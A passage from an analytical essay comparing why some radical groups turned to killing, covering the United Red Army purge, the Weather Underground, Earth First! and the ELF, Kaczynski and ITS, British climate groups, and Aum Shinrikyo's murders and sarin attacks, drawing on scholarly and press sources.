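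Mori spoke briefly with a colleague and then told the group that Ozaki had died of shock on realizing that he could not be communized. He called it "death by defeatism". Steinhoff regards this as the point of no return. Everyone present had beaten Ozaki, so if the beating had killed him, they were all murderers. Mori's explanation spared them that conclusion, but it also committed them to believing that a stronger person would have lived and that they could be safe only by becoming stronger. Mori's later confession suggests that the death frightened him and that the explanation calmed him as well, rather than that he was cynically manipulating the group.

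More Red Army members arrived in time to hear it. One of them, Shindo, died within a day. Toyama, who had been slow to hit him, told a meeting that she wanted to be a revolutionary and did not want to die. Mori took this as proof of weakness. When Kojima died after days of hunger and cold, Nagata asked Toyama whether burying the body might cure her fear. Toyama dug the grave at night in the snow while the others watched, and began hitting the corpse. Toyama died about a week later.

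By then the group was tying victims to posts or trees outdoors in freezing weather. Members mistook confusion caused by hunger and pain for defiance, and grew angry with the victims for failing to improve so that the violence could stop. The group sentenced two other men to death, then stabbed and strangled them.

Two leaders did object. After the third death, Yamada Takashi angrily told Mori that confronting people with death did not seem to make them revolutionaries. Mori replied that a true revolutionary's spirit could overcome any physical limit, and Yamada gave way. He later became the twelfth victim. After five deaths, Sakaguchi said he was sick of it all and wanted to leave the central committee. The others treated this as a plea for reassurance and talked him into staying. Both men spoke only within the committee, so ordinary members did not learn that any leader had doubts.

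Mori regularly sent members on errands in twos and threes, choosing people who did not know each other well enough to speak freely. Some who could have escaped came back because they were carrying the group's money or had a report to deliver. Others came back because they had a lover or relative in the camp, or because they were wanted by the police and had nowhere else to go.

The killing stopped after Mori and Nagata went to Tokyo in early February. Without them the camp's discipline weakened, and members sent on errands began to desert. Police caught the two leaders as they returned. Five men, including Sakaguchi and Kato's brothers, fled over the mountains to a lodge called Asama Sanso, where they took the caretaker's wife hostage and held off riot police for ten days. Two officers and a passerby died of gunshot wounds. Student activists around the country watched on television and cheered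 for the five until police began digging up bodies.

### Why only one group drew back

Steinhoff partly blames Japanese habits, particularly deference to leaders and the expectation that people will drop their objections once a group agrees. These habits may have contributed, but Weatherman's collectives also punished dissent severely in the United States, so national culture is at best part of the explanation. A more specific difference is that factions of the Japanese left had for some time beaten captured rivals to make them reflect on their errors. *What are the limits of political violence?* (de Vargas, 2024) examines the killing of one such rival, the student Ebihara Toshio, in August 1970. Mori's followers therefore had a precedent for combining self-criticism with beating. Most intense group sessions, from those of American therapy groups to the long psychological sessions at Leverage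 Research, have not involved beatings.

The way the first deaths happened probably mattered more. The townhouse explosion was public, and the group could not use theory to hide its cause. The survivors could call it a terrible mistake without admitting that they had killed their friends, and they could put much of the blame on Robbins, who was dead. Ozaki was killed in a remote cabin by the same people who then had to explain his death, and they could not have stopped without admitting what they had done.

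Weather's leaders also lived apart from the New York cell and could meet elsewhere to argue about it, and their followers had friends in the cities and could quit. In the mountains, Mori gave his explanation within hours, and nobody outside the camp knew there was anything to explain. The purge's end supports the view that isolation mattered, since members began to leave once its two leaders were away. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of isolation from that of Mori's personality or the rivalry between the merged factions. Statistical work on splinter groups is a better test of such explanations.

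The Weather Underground drew back from lethal violence in 1970, but Boudin, who had escaped from the townhouse, took part in a 1981 robbery near New York City in which a guard and two police officers died.

Arrest led others to leave the armed struggle. Zwerman and Steinhoff (2012), in *The Remains of the Movement*, followed 90 people from twelve American and Japanese underground groups and found that defense committees and trial supporters helped them give up violence. These networks, which had earlier helped make the violence possible, gave prisoners a way to remain part of the movement without fighting. Sakaguchi had the chance to return to fighting in 1975, when former comrades seized hostages in Kuala Lumpur and demanded his release. He refused over the telephone, saying, "I've decided violence was the wrong way to pursue the struggle."

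## Radical environmentalists and anti-technology bombers

The Weather Underground gave up its plans to kill people only after a bomb killed three of its own members. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of environmental saboteurs, published a rule against harming people, and no attack in its name is known to have killed anyone. During some of the same years, Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor living in a cabin in Montana, mailed bombs to scientists and businesspeople. A small group in Mexico began imitating him in 2011. All of them thought that industrial society was already a disaster or was heading for one.

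### Earth First! and the dispute over tree spiking

In the late 1970s Dave Foreman was the chief lobbyist of the Wilderness Society, an established conservation group. The US Forest Service was then reviewing its roadless land and refused to protect many areas that conservationists considered biologically important. According to Taylor (2018), in *Radical Environmentalism’s Print History*, this defeat persuaded Foreman and a few friends that lobbying and elections had failed. In 1980 they founded Earth First!, with the slogan "No compromise in defense of mother earth!"

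Members of Earth First! soon adopted deep ecology, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's view that all living things have value whether or not people can use them. Many also expected a collapse. In *Earth First!*, her 1995 history of the movement, the political scientist Martha Lee describes a shared belief in an imminent "biological meltdown" that would wipe out many species, possibly including humans. Foreman wanted to save as much wilderness as possible before industrial civilization destroyed itself.

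Most of the movement's work consisted of blockades, lawsuits and sitting in trees that loggers wanted to cut. It also favored sabotage, which members called monkeywrenching after *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, Edward Abbey's 1975 novel about four friends who wreck bulldozers. The most disputed form was tree spiking, in which activists drove metal into trees to make them dangerous to saw. The spikers were supposed to warn the Forest Service so that nobody would cut the trees. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Environmental ‘Warriors’ Use Radical Tactics to Make Point* reported that no one had yet been hurt.

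In May 1987 a saw at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California, struck a large nail inside a log. The blade broke, and a twelve-foot piece hit George Alexander, a 23-year-old mill worker, in the face and throat, breaking his jaw in five places and cutting his jugular vein. *The Secret History of Tree Spiking* (Bari, 1993), by an Earth First! organizer who later interviewed Alexander, is the fullest account. Judi Bari thought Earth First! had almost certainly not spiked the tree, because it was too young to interest a movement then concerned with ancient forest. The sheriff's suspect was a survivalist who admitted spiking trees on his own land nearby, but with smaller nails. He reportedly failed a lie detector test, and the case ended without charges.

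Bari wanted mill workers as allies, and her account puts much of the blame on the company, which had kept the saw running although Alexander and others had complained of cracks in the blade. She criticizes her own movement just as strongly. Foreman told reporters that he was more concerned about forests, owls and salmon, and that "nobody is forcing people to cut those trees". Bari thought that people who advocate a tactic are responsible for its results, whoever carries it out. In April 1990 she and several other northern Californians publicly renounced tree spiking. A few groups in Oregon joined them, but most of Earth First! did not, and some members called them traitors. But according to Lee, the renunciation hinted that mill workers might sabotage their own machines, and some of its signers later returned to advocating spikes.

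By then the movement was under heavy pressure from outside. The FBI had placed an undercover agent in a small group of saboteurs in Arizona, and in May 1989 it arrested them as they began to cut down a power line tower. It also arrested Foreman, accusing him of funding the plan. The agent accidentally recorded himself saying that Foreman was not the main culprit but was "the guy we need to pop to send a message". A year later a bomb exploded under Bari's car seat in Oakland and crippled her. The police arrested Bari and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, for carrying the bomb. Prosecutors never charged anyone with planting it. In 2002 a jury awarded Cherney and Bari's estate $4.4 million for violations of their civil rights.

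Earth First! split that summer. Foreman and his friends cared only about wilderness and had little hope for people. A younger and larger faction, strong on the West Coast, also wanted social justice and hoped for a better society after the collapse. Foreman asked for "a no-fault divorce" and left to publish a conservation journal.

Lee expected Foreman's side to be more dangerous because its members gave human life no special status and no longer belonged to a group the police could watch. She was wrong. By the time her book came out, Foreman was on the board of the Sierra Club, the country's best-known conservation organization, and support for arson was growing in the more anarchist movement he had left.

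### The Earth Liberation Front

British members of Earth First! founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in 1992 because they thought the movement's commitment to nonviolence was too strict. They modeled it on the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), which had been freeing laboratory animals and damaging property since 1976. Both names soon spread to the United States.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had no headquarters, leader or list of members. It published three guidelines, and anyone who followed them could act in its name. Activists were to inflict economic damage on those who profited from destroying nature, to educate the public, and "to take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human and non-human". The ELF called these guidelines nonviolent because it did not regard destroying property as violence. In one communiqué, it described a global crisis that threatened all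 life on Earth.

Working without leaders protected saboteurs, since an arrested member could betray only the few people in the same cell. But it also left no one to restrain a cell that wanted to go further. The ELF's guidelines partly made up for this, because an attack that ignored them did not count as the group's. Even so, in a 2002 communiqué, saboteurs claiming a fire at a Forest Service laboratory in Pennsylvania warned that they would take up guns where necessary. They also promised never to harm innocent life, and no shooting followed.

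The ELF's best-known attack came in October 1998, when arsonists burned a restaurant and other buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado. The resort was about to expand into forest that might have sheltered lynx, which are rare in the state. *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history of such attacks from the homeland security news site HSToday, puts the damage at $12 million. Theresa Kintz, an editor of Earth First!'s journal, defended the fire in print. Many readers objected that arson endangered activists and hurt the cause.

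The Vail arsonists belonged to a cell in the Pacific Northwest that called itself the Family and set more than twenty fires. Investigators made no progress on the case for years. Then Jacob Ferguson, a member of the cell, agreed to help the FBI, and in 2004 he secretly recorded conversations with his old friends about the fires. Agents made the first arrests in December 2005, and more indictments followed in 2006. William Rodgers, whom investigators identified as the man who set the Vail fires, killed himself in jail. About two-thirds of those arrested cooperated and named others, according to Taylor, and their friends argued bitterly over whether to shun them.

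In *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks*, Chermak, Freilich and colleagues (2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the ELF and ALF in the United States between 1995 and 2010, none of which killed anyone. Only about a third led to an arrest, and courts convicted 59 people, one of whom had taken part in fifteen attacks. Most of them worked in small informal groups of people who knew each other, and very few had been visible in legal protest beforehand. Nearly all pleaded guilty, though the researchers had expected true believers to use their trials as a platform. Attacks dropped sharply in 2006. The Family had disbanded in 2001, so if the arrests of its members caused the drop, they did so by deterring other people.

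A count limited to the ELF and ALF could miss killings, because both groups disowned attacks on people and a killer would probably have used another name. Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012), in *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, included everyone on the movements' violent fringes. They found 1,069 criminal incidents in the United States from 1970 to 2007, of which 600 were for animal rights and 391 for the environment, with the rest mixed or unclear. They classed 17% as terrorism, under a definition that covers lasting damage to property. Ten incidents injured people, and nine of those injured only one person.

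It is doubtful that activists were responsible for the only death in the data. In February 1990 somebody shot and killed Hyram Kitchen, the dean of a veterinary school in Tennessee, in his driveway, a month after animal rights groups threatened to kill a dean every month. Nobody claimed responsibility for the murder, and federal investigators have been reluctant to blame activists for it.

Several of the lists used for this count come from the activists' opponents, including the fur industry and a foundation that promotes animal research. These organizations had a strong incentive to record injuries, so the researchers probably missed few serious ones. Property damage is harder to total because most records don't list a dollar amount. The listed amounts total more than $194 million, including $50 million for one ELF fire at a San Diego apartment complex.

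In the same data, animal rights activists aimed 26% of their incidents at particular people, compared with 5% for environmentalists, though this category includes glued locks and pies in the face as well as bomb threats. In the peak year, 2005, almost half of all incidents targeted people. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, calls the ALF an ambivalent case because it told activists to avoid harming living beings, but some of them intimidated and hurt people. Activists who wanted to go further did so under other names, such as the Animal Rights Militia.

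### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and then moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were the owner of a computer store, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. In 1979 one of his bombs caught fire on an airliner with 78 people on board but did not bring the plane down.

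In 1995 Ted Kaczynski promised to stop his bombings if a major newspaper printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the Washington Post did so. He argued that modern technology is a single system that takes away people's freedom and leaves them nothing meaningful to strive for. He thought reform could not work, because the system always adapts people to its needs. He also warned that people might hand over so many decisions to intelligent machines that they would become too dependent on them to turn them off. He wanted a revolution against the whole system. He worked alone but claimed to write for a group, and explained that "we've had to kill people" to reach the public with this message. His brother recognized his writing style and told the FBI, which arrested him in April 1996.

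Scholars disagree about how close Kaczynski was to the environmental movement. Taylor shows that he was a long-time reader of *Live Wild or Die*, an anarchist tabloid by people from Earth First!, which printed a hit list of supposed enemies of nature with their addresses. Drawing on a biography of Kaczynski, Taylor writes that he chose one of the people he killed from that list. HSToday argues that he was no environmentalist, because he wanted to free human beings and saw any benefit to nature as secondary. His first bomb came two years before Earth First! existed, so the movement cannot have led him to start bombing, but its publications may well have influenced his later choice of targets.

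Kaczynski's private journals suggest another motive. In 1971, years before the first bomb, he wrote that what he planned to do was "simply personal revenge" and that he did not expect to achieve anything by it. According to his biographer Alston Chase, he also wrote an essay against technological progress that year, which already contained most of the ideas of *Industrial Society and Its Future*. Both the argument and the wish for revenge therefore predated the bombings, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the murders. Many later readers have assumed that the argument alone led him to kill.

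Most, but not all, of the movement rejected Kaczynski after his arrest. In 1999 Kintz, who had defended the Vail arson, interviewed him in prison. Activists at a large gathering agreed that the journal should not print the interview, and Kintz left the staff and published the interview in Britain. That year Kaczynski also wrote to the journal, urging the "real revolutionaries" in Earth First! to leave and form their own movement, but hardly anyone seems to have done so.

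### Individualists Tending to the Wild

In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials) claimed responsibility. It had been sending bombs to nanotechnology researchers since that spring. The group feared that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would produce tiny machines able to copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. The American engineer Eric Drexler had described this possibility, known as the "gray goo" scenario, in 1986. He later considered such an accident very unlikely.

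At this stage ITS took both its arguments and its method from Kaczynski, but they soon disagreed about revolution. He believed that a disciplined movement could bring down the technological system, and he hoped that people would live better afterward. In 2012 ITS stopped talking about revolution because it had come to see it as a fantasy, and Kaczynski repudiated the group the same year. From then on it attacked without expecting to win. HSToday quotes a declaration of war on "civilization, the human race, and progress" and reports that members praised the Islamic State and the gunman who killed worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. By 2016 several other extremist groups had also disowned ITS.

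HSToday suggests that these rejections made the remaining members more extreme. That is plausible, since members who still hoped to persuade others had good reason to leave. But the group had injured people before its allies rejected it, so isolation cannot explain how the violence began.

The number of people ITS has killed is hard to establish. The group claimed the murder of a biotechnologist who was shot in Cuernavaca in November 2011, but it did so more than a year later, and police had treated the killing as a robbery. In 2017 it claimed the death of a young woman, Lesvy Berlín Osorio, on the main campus of Mexico's national university, but a court later convicted her boyfriend. According to HSToday, the group also falsely claimed several murders in the United States. The parcel bombs of 2011 are well established, as is a bomb that slightly injured the chairman of Chile's state copper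 company in January 2017, which a Chilean branch claimed. Because ITS regards every human being as a fair target, it can take credit for any unexplained death, so its own list of victims is nearly worthless as evidence.

### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, treats attackers like Kaczynski and ITS as part of a distinct tradition. In his view, anti-technology extremists see all technology as one self-sustaining "mega-machine" and want to eradicate it. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), published two months after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, he finds such views among some anarchists, some radical ecologists and some fascists who want to protect nature for their own race.

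He sorts their grievances by the kind of security they believe technology threatens. Material grievances are about threats to livelihoods, such as lost jobs, exploitation and growing inequality. Ontological grievances are about identity, including the feeling that machines have made life meaningless or taken away people's control over it. Existential grievances are about the survival of humanity, nature or civilization. The grievances in Kaczynski's essay are mainly ontological. The gray goo that ITS feared in 2011 was an existential threat, like the extinction that many people now fear from AI.

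Lubrano also distinguishes attacks on infrastructure, which are meant to disable the technological system, from attacks on people who represent it. He complains that terrorism databases have often listed Kaczynski as an environmentalist, which hides the tradition he belonged to. The ELF does not fit Lubrano's description well, since most of its cells burned specific buildings for specific ecological reasons and did not demand the end of all technology.

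The scheme is useful for comparing attackers' stated grievances, but much less useful for explaining their violence, because millions of people share these grievances and never attack anyone. Lubrano makes this point, and warns that treating peaceful critics as a security threat could help extremists recruit. His claim that anti-technology violence has been quietly rising for fifteen years is hard to check because, as he acknowledges, nobody has yet compiled a global database of such attacks.

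### The climate groups

Activists founded Extinction Rebellion in Britain in 2018 and named it for the possibility of extinction. The group demanded that the government declare a climate emergency, and co-founder Roger Hallam predicted that climate change would kill billions of people this century. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and the police made over a thousand arrests.

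The group soon quarreled over tactics. Most of its leaders refused to support a plan by Hallam and others to close Heathrow Airport by flying toy drones nearby. In October 2019, despite opposition from many members, two protesters climbed onto an Underground train at rush hour, and angry commuters dragged them down. Hallam then moved on to new groups, and in 2022 he helped start Just Stop Oil. Its supporters threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting and climbed above London's orbital motorway to stop traffic. At the end of 2022 Extinction Rebellion announced that it would mostly give up disrupting the public, while Just Stop Oil carried on until 2025.

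Just Stop Oil was a splinter group and a radical flank, and its founders believed that a catastrophe was close. Neither it nor Extinction Rebellion produced a campaign of killing, or even arson. One reason is that their founders had read research on civil resistance and believed governments would give way if enough peaceful people openly went to jail. Activists trained in nonviolence, gave their names and waited for the police. An organization like this has little use for secret cells, and its leaders generally know what its members are planning.

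In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, the Swedish writer Andreas Malm urged the climate movement to start destroying property. Since about 2011, the American group Deep Green Resistance has called for secret cells to sabotage the energy supply, and it asks activists to consider when they might take up arms. These arguments have had many readers, but no campaign of killing has followed from them. Researchers have since run experiments on whether radical tactics help a cause, which is a separate question from whether those tactics lead to murder.

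### Why most of them did not kill

How much each group valued human life does not explain the difference. Earth First! ranked people equal with other species, and one of its writers suggested that AIDS might solve overpopulation, yet its members are not known to have killed anyone. Kaczynski killed three people in the name of human freedom. ITS is the only case in which contempt for humanity and attacks on people clearly went together, and its bombings began before the contempt did.

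A group's ideas about how to win are a better guide to its use of violence. The ELF assumed that companies would stop destroying nature if it cost them enough money, so burning a building was a success in itself, but killing a guard would have been a disaster. Kaczynski wanted national attention for an argument and believed murder would get it. ITS came to regard violence as its own reward. This explanation also covers the climate groups. Its weakness is that people can choose a theory to suit what they already want to do, and Kaczynski's journals suggest he may have done so.

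Other people's opinions mattered too. Carson and colleagues interviewed 25 environmental and animal rights activists, eight of whom had criminal records from protests, mostly for minor offenses such as trespassing. When asked about illegal attacks, they mentioned prison and lost careers, but also damage to the movement's reputation and their own sense of right and wrong. Several said that violence would contradict a cause based on respect for life. The interviewees were mostly students and had volunteered, so they don't represent arsonists. Still, the ELF's cells consisted largely of friends and drew on the sympathy of people much like these activists. Kaczynski had nobody whose good opinion he could lose by killing, and ITS had a few allies but carried on without them.

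Police pressure does not reliably distinguish the groups that killed from those that did not. Taylor writes that in the mid-1990s many activists became convinced it was time to work underground because they felt they were losing and that the government was growing more repressive. The same combination had driven American and Japanese radicals into hiding around 1970, but the activists who went underground in the 1990s already had a rule against killing and continued to follow it.

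They were also lucky. Large fires at night can kill firefighters, or someone sleeping where no one is supposed to be, and precautions reduce that danger but don't remove it. Tree spiking also involved precautions. Alexander lived because a coworker held his veins closed for an hour until the ambulance came.

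## Aum Shinrikyo, 1984 to 1995

Like the Earth Liberation Front, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo began with a rule against killing. In early sermons, its founder upheld the Buddhist precept against taking life. Its members first killed one of their own and only later attacked strangers. By the spring of 1995 they had murdered more than 25 people, most of them with nerve gas.

### From yoga classes to communes

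Matsumoto Chizuo, who later called himself Asahara Shoko, came from a poor family in southern Japan and was nearly blind. He worked as an acupuncturist and seller of herbal remedies, then opened a small yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. Some of his first pupils were office workers who found their jobs unfulfilling. The next year an occult magazine printed a photograph in which he seemed to float above the floor in the lotus position, and many more people came.

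Asahara soon began to claim a mission to save the world. He taught that materialism had built up enough bad karma, the moral debt that in Buddhist belief shapes a person's next life, to bring disaster by the end of the century. At first he thought people could prevent it if 30,000 Aum followers gave up ordinary life and reached enlightenment, because their spiritual power would cancel the debt. This was an avertive belief in Wessinger's sense, and it set a target that anyone could check.

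*オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on prison interviews with former leaders, puts the number of Aum's renunciates at 3 at the end of 1986 and 390 three years later. One reason there were not more is that renunciates had to cut off their families and friends and give Aum everything they owned. They lived as monks and nuns in rural communes, where they fasted and did harsh physical exercises. Followers could pay thousands of dollars to drink a little of Asahara's blood, which supposedly passed on his good karma. Some recruits were minors, and their parents complained.

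In 1988 Asahara grew impatient with disciples who progressed slowly and began having them beaten. That year his wife, who had no interest in religion, refused to join the movement. He hit her fifty times with a cane and shut her in a dark room for seven weeks. She gave in, rose to the movement's second-highest rank, and later said she was grateful.

### The first deaths

Majima Terayuki, a follower, died during training in the autumn of 1988. Danzig and colleagues describe an accidental drowning, while Fair Observer's *Aum Shinrikyo’s Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015) attributes the death to heart failure during an exercise in cold water. A passage on the website Apologetics Index disputes the word "accidental", because Aum used such exercises as punishment and Majima had wanted to leave. Prosecutors never charged anyone, so no court has ruled on how he died.

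Aum was about to seek legal recognition as a religious organization. Asahara gathered his senior followers, told them that publicity about a death would make the movement lose momentum, and asked for their opinions. His wife proposed saying nothing if they could make the death impossible to discover. Nobody objected, and they burned the body and scattered the ashes in a lake. The cover-up was the leaders' first crime, and it set a precedent for breaking the law whenever the mission seemed to require it.

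Majima's friend Taguchi Shuji knew about the cover-up. In February 1989 he lost faith in Aum and decided to leave. Asahara had him tied up in a shipping container and sent five men to ask whether he still meant to go. They reported that he did, and Asahara told them to kill him. One of the five, Ouchi Toshihiro, testified years later that Asahara always assigned each crime to several people. They watched each other, and each could assume that somebody else would speak up if the order was wrong.

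The killers in the United Red Army's mountain camp had told themselves that they were helping their victims to improve, but Aum's leaders knew that they had silenced a witness and needed to justify it. Asahara did so in a sermon on April 7. In Tibetan Buddhism, *poa* is a ritual that guides a dead person's spirit to a better rebirth. Asahara had performed it for members and their relatives, and he now applied it to the living. He taught that a person who harms the truth collects bad karma and will spend ages in hell, but that if an enlightened master has that person killed, the sins stop and the next life is better. Aum explained Majima's death similarly, as help for a disciple who could not reach enlightenment in this life, and Mori had said almost the same of the first man to die in his camp.

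Aum taught that everyone who lived in the material world was collecting bad karma. By this reasoning, killing almost anyone could count as a kindness, and only Asahara could judge who needed to be killed.

### The Sakamoto family

Officials in Tokyo at first refused Aum's application for legal recognition because of complaints from members' parents. Members crowded into the officials' offices, demonstrated and threatened to sue, and the city gave way in August 1989. Recognition brought tax advantages and some legal protection from state interference.

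That October a weekly magazine began a seven-part series on Aum. Families who read it formed an association and hired a lawyer, Sakamoto Tsutsumi. Aum claimed that Kyoto University researchers had found unique DNA in Asahara's blood, but Sakamoto established that the university had never tested it. He seems to have wanted only to end Aum's more dangerous practices. He met Aum's representatives on October 31, and after an angry argument he said he would make his findings public.

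Four days later six followers broke into Sakamoto's apartment at night and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son. They had planned to ambush him alone on his way home from work, but had overlooked that it was a public holiday. Asahara assured the killers that the family would be reborn in a higher world, and had an aide read them the law under which they could be hanged.

One of the six was Nakagawa Tomomasa, a 27-year-old doctor who had been a renunciate for about two months. He is often quoted as saying that he felt elated to be chosen, since it meant he had risen above ordinary morality, but he told Danzig's team that he was "nervous and depressed" afterward. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of the guru's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa said this built his trust in Asahara. When asked about the later violence,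 he said that "unfortunately" none of it had troubled him.

The two statements may describe different weeks, so both could be true. Together they suggest that the doctrine was enough to get a new member to kill, but that Asahara needed isolation and constant repetition to keep the member from breaking down afterward.

### The election and the turn against the world

Aum ran 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament in February 1990. Its members campaigned with balloons and stuffed toys, and Asahara predicted victory. He received 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. The campaign cost about $7 million, and some renunciates who had left the communes to work on it went back to their old lives.

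Asahara blamed a world conspiracy that included Freemasons and Jews. In April he invited followers to a seminar on the island of Ishigaki to escape a coming disaster, while a small team secretly tried to cause it by spreading a biological toxin around Tokyo. The toxin did not work, and nobody outside Aum noticed. About a thousand people came to Ishigaki, and many became renunciates. Most groups whose predictions fail have to explain the failure, but Aum still gained recruits from the fear of a disaster its leaders had tried to cause.

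From then on, Asahara taught that only his followers would survive and that the rest of humanity deserved its punishment. He moved the predicted date of the final war from 1999 to 1997, and then to 1995. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, which relies heavily on the religion scholar Ian Reader, places the main change between 1989 and 1991. Danzig and colleagues see the first signs in 1988, when recruitment was already far below its target. They also report that before the election Asahara had decided to hasten the end and to treat a defeat as a divine sign to proceed. If so, he already had a plan, and the voters' ridicule removed his last alternative to it.

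### Why scientists joined

Aum recruited many members at universities where Asahara lectured. The scientists among them did not join to make weapons, since most arrived before Aum had such plans. Murai Hideo had studied astrophysics and worked in a steel company's research department, where he lost interest within two years. Endo Seiichi was a graduate student studying viruses. Tsuchiya Masami, who had a master's degree in chemistry, had an out-of-body experience at an Aum center and wanted a rational explanation for it. His parents locked him in at home in 1991, but he escaped and returned to Aum. Nakagawa had fallen into trances without any training and hoped Aum could explain them.

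Fair Observer concludes that such people were sincere believers who had done well in the Japanese career system and found no meaning in it. It rejects the popular idea that Asahara brainwashed them, pointing out that groups like Aum lose most recruits quickly, which would be odd if they could control minds. This is a good argument about people who came to a few yoga classes, but it is weaker for renunciates in the 1990s, because Aum kidnapped some of those who fled and brought them back.

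Murai oversaw Aum's weapons work. Endo ran the biological program, and Tsuchiya was a central figure in the chemical one. Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, helped at various points. The leaders kept most of the work among themselves for secrecy, which also excluded people with better skills. Asahara granted authority for devotion and endurance, so he often left technical decisions to people who were bad at making them. The biological weapons never killed anyone, and the group had repeated accidents. Danzig and colleagues found that these failures did not deter the group, and that nobody openly resisted the move from killing by ordinary means to using biological and chemical weapons.

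Rank also motivated the senior disciples, who competed for Asahara's favor. Some suggested people to kill in order to win it. Many other members, including some quite senior ones, knew nothing about the weapons.

### Matsumoto, Tokyo and the police

On June 27, 1994, Aum released the nerve gas sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. It was targeting judges in a court case involving the group. Seven people died soon afterward and more than 500 were injured. An eighth victim, Kono Sumiko, never recovered and died in 2008.

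The police at first suspected her husband, Kono Yoshiyuki, who had called for help that night. By then they had missed several chances to stop Aum. Relatives who searched the Sakamotos' apartment found an Aum badge and a wallet that no burglar would have left. Police took 16 days to visit the group, and by then Asahara had gone to Germany with some of the killers. In February 1990 one of the killers, Okazaki Kazuaki, ran off with $1.5 million of Aum's money. He anonymously sent the police a map showing where the child was buried, but they searched the area and didn't find the body. He then bargained with Asahara for a share of the money in return for his silence.

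The police were slow to act partly because Aum was a recognized religion that met every inquiry with protests and lawsuits, and partly because Japan's police are organized by prefecture and Aum's crimes were spread over several. Early in 1995 newspapers reported traces of sarin near Aum's main commune, but the police still did not raid it. On February 28, members kidnapped Kariya Kiyoshi, a Tokyo man whose sister belonged to Aum, to get money from him, and he died while they held him. The Tokyo police now had a case in their own jurisdiction and prepared to search Aum's buildings.

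Asahara learned on March 18 that police planned a raid. Two days later, followers released sarin on rush-hour trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the station under the government district and next to police headquarters. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, and a fourteenth victim died many years later. Some writers see it as the opening of Asahara's final war, but according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, he more likely wanted to disrupt the raid, which the timing supports.

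The raids went ahead on March 22. Within months most of the leaders were in custody and 80 to 90% of the members had left. Courts convicted more than a hundred people, and in July 2018 Japan hanged Asahara and twelve others.

Danzig and colleagues judge that the police were far too lenient. They also find that even occasional searches, or the expectation of one, seriously delayed the weapons program. An early and determined investigation would probably have saved many lives. By March 1995, however, Aum had nerve gas, and the threat of a search had become a reason to use it.

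### The dispute over causes

Hayashi Ikuo, a heart surgeon who took part in the subway attack, blamed Asahara's character. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Inside Matsumoto's Head* (2003), an analysis Hayashi wrote in prison traces Asahara's hunger for domination back to the age of six. Hayashi submitted it in his own defense, so he had a strong motive to make his guru look irresistible. But there is independent evidence that Asahara was domineering. He extorted money from classmates at his school for the blind and was fined for assault in 1976. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), also considered Asahara a megalomaniac, but thought that guru and disciples depended on each other. The disciples' eagerness for a doctrine that gave them power over life and death supports Lifton's view.

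Outside pressure explains less of Aum's violence than of the violence at Waco, where the killing began with a federal raid. Reader describes Aum as a religious movement whose friction with the wider world escalated into violence, but much of that friction came after the violence had begun. Asahara's followers were beating members in 1988, and they killed Taguchi eight months before the magazine series. Aum also provoked many of its quarrels, for example by ignoring planning laws where it built communes. Public rejection may have mattered more than hostility. Reader considers Aum's failure to win the following Asahara wanted a significant factor in its turn to violence.

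The early cover-up best explains the first murders. Hiding Majima's death made Taguchi a danger to the leaders, and killing Taguchi left them with a murder to hide, so they killed Sakamoto when he began asking questions. Doctrine cannot have caused the first of these murders, because Asahara preached the new version of poa only afterward, but it made the later ones easier to order and carry out.

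Any explanation of Aum's attempt to poison Tokyo in 1990 has to include Asahara's belief that the world had rejected him and had to be punished, and a group of disciples who had already learned to call murder a kindness. Concealment does not explain the attempt, which protected no secret and risked exposing all of the group's secrets.

### Aleph and Hikari no Wa

The government stripped Aum of its status as a religious organization but decided in 1997 not to ban it, partly out of concern for religious freedom. The remaining members apologized for the group's crimes and took the name Aleph in 2000. In 2007 Joyu Fumihiro, Aum's former spokesman, left to found Hikari no Wa ("circle of light"). He had served time for perjury but had no direct part in the violence. A third group has formed around a woman named Yamada Misako. About a thousand people still belong to the successor groups.

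Aleph and Yamada's group openly profess absolute devotion to Asahara and hang his portrait in their halls. Hikari no Wa says it has left him behind, but the Public Security Intelligence Agency, which monitors all three groups, calls this a disguise. Its yearly review, 公安調査庁's *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, accuses Hikari no Wa of displaying Buddhist paintings that stand for Asahara and of making pilgrimages to places linked with him. This is weaker evidence of devotion than hanging his portrait, but the commission that rules on the agency's requests agreed that all three groups remain devoted to him, and said they keep a doctrine that implicitly encourages murder (公安審査委員会, *談話*, 2024). Scholars have tended to take the groups' renunciation of violence more seriously, and none of the groups has carried out an attack like those of the 1990s.

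All three are legal but under surveillance. They must report their members and assets every three months, and officials may search their buildings. According to 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026), the agency carried out 106 searches between January 2024 and October 2026.

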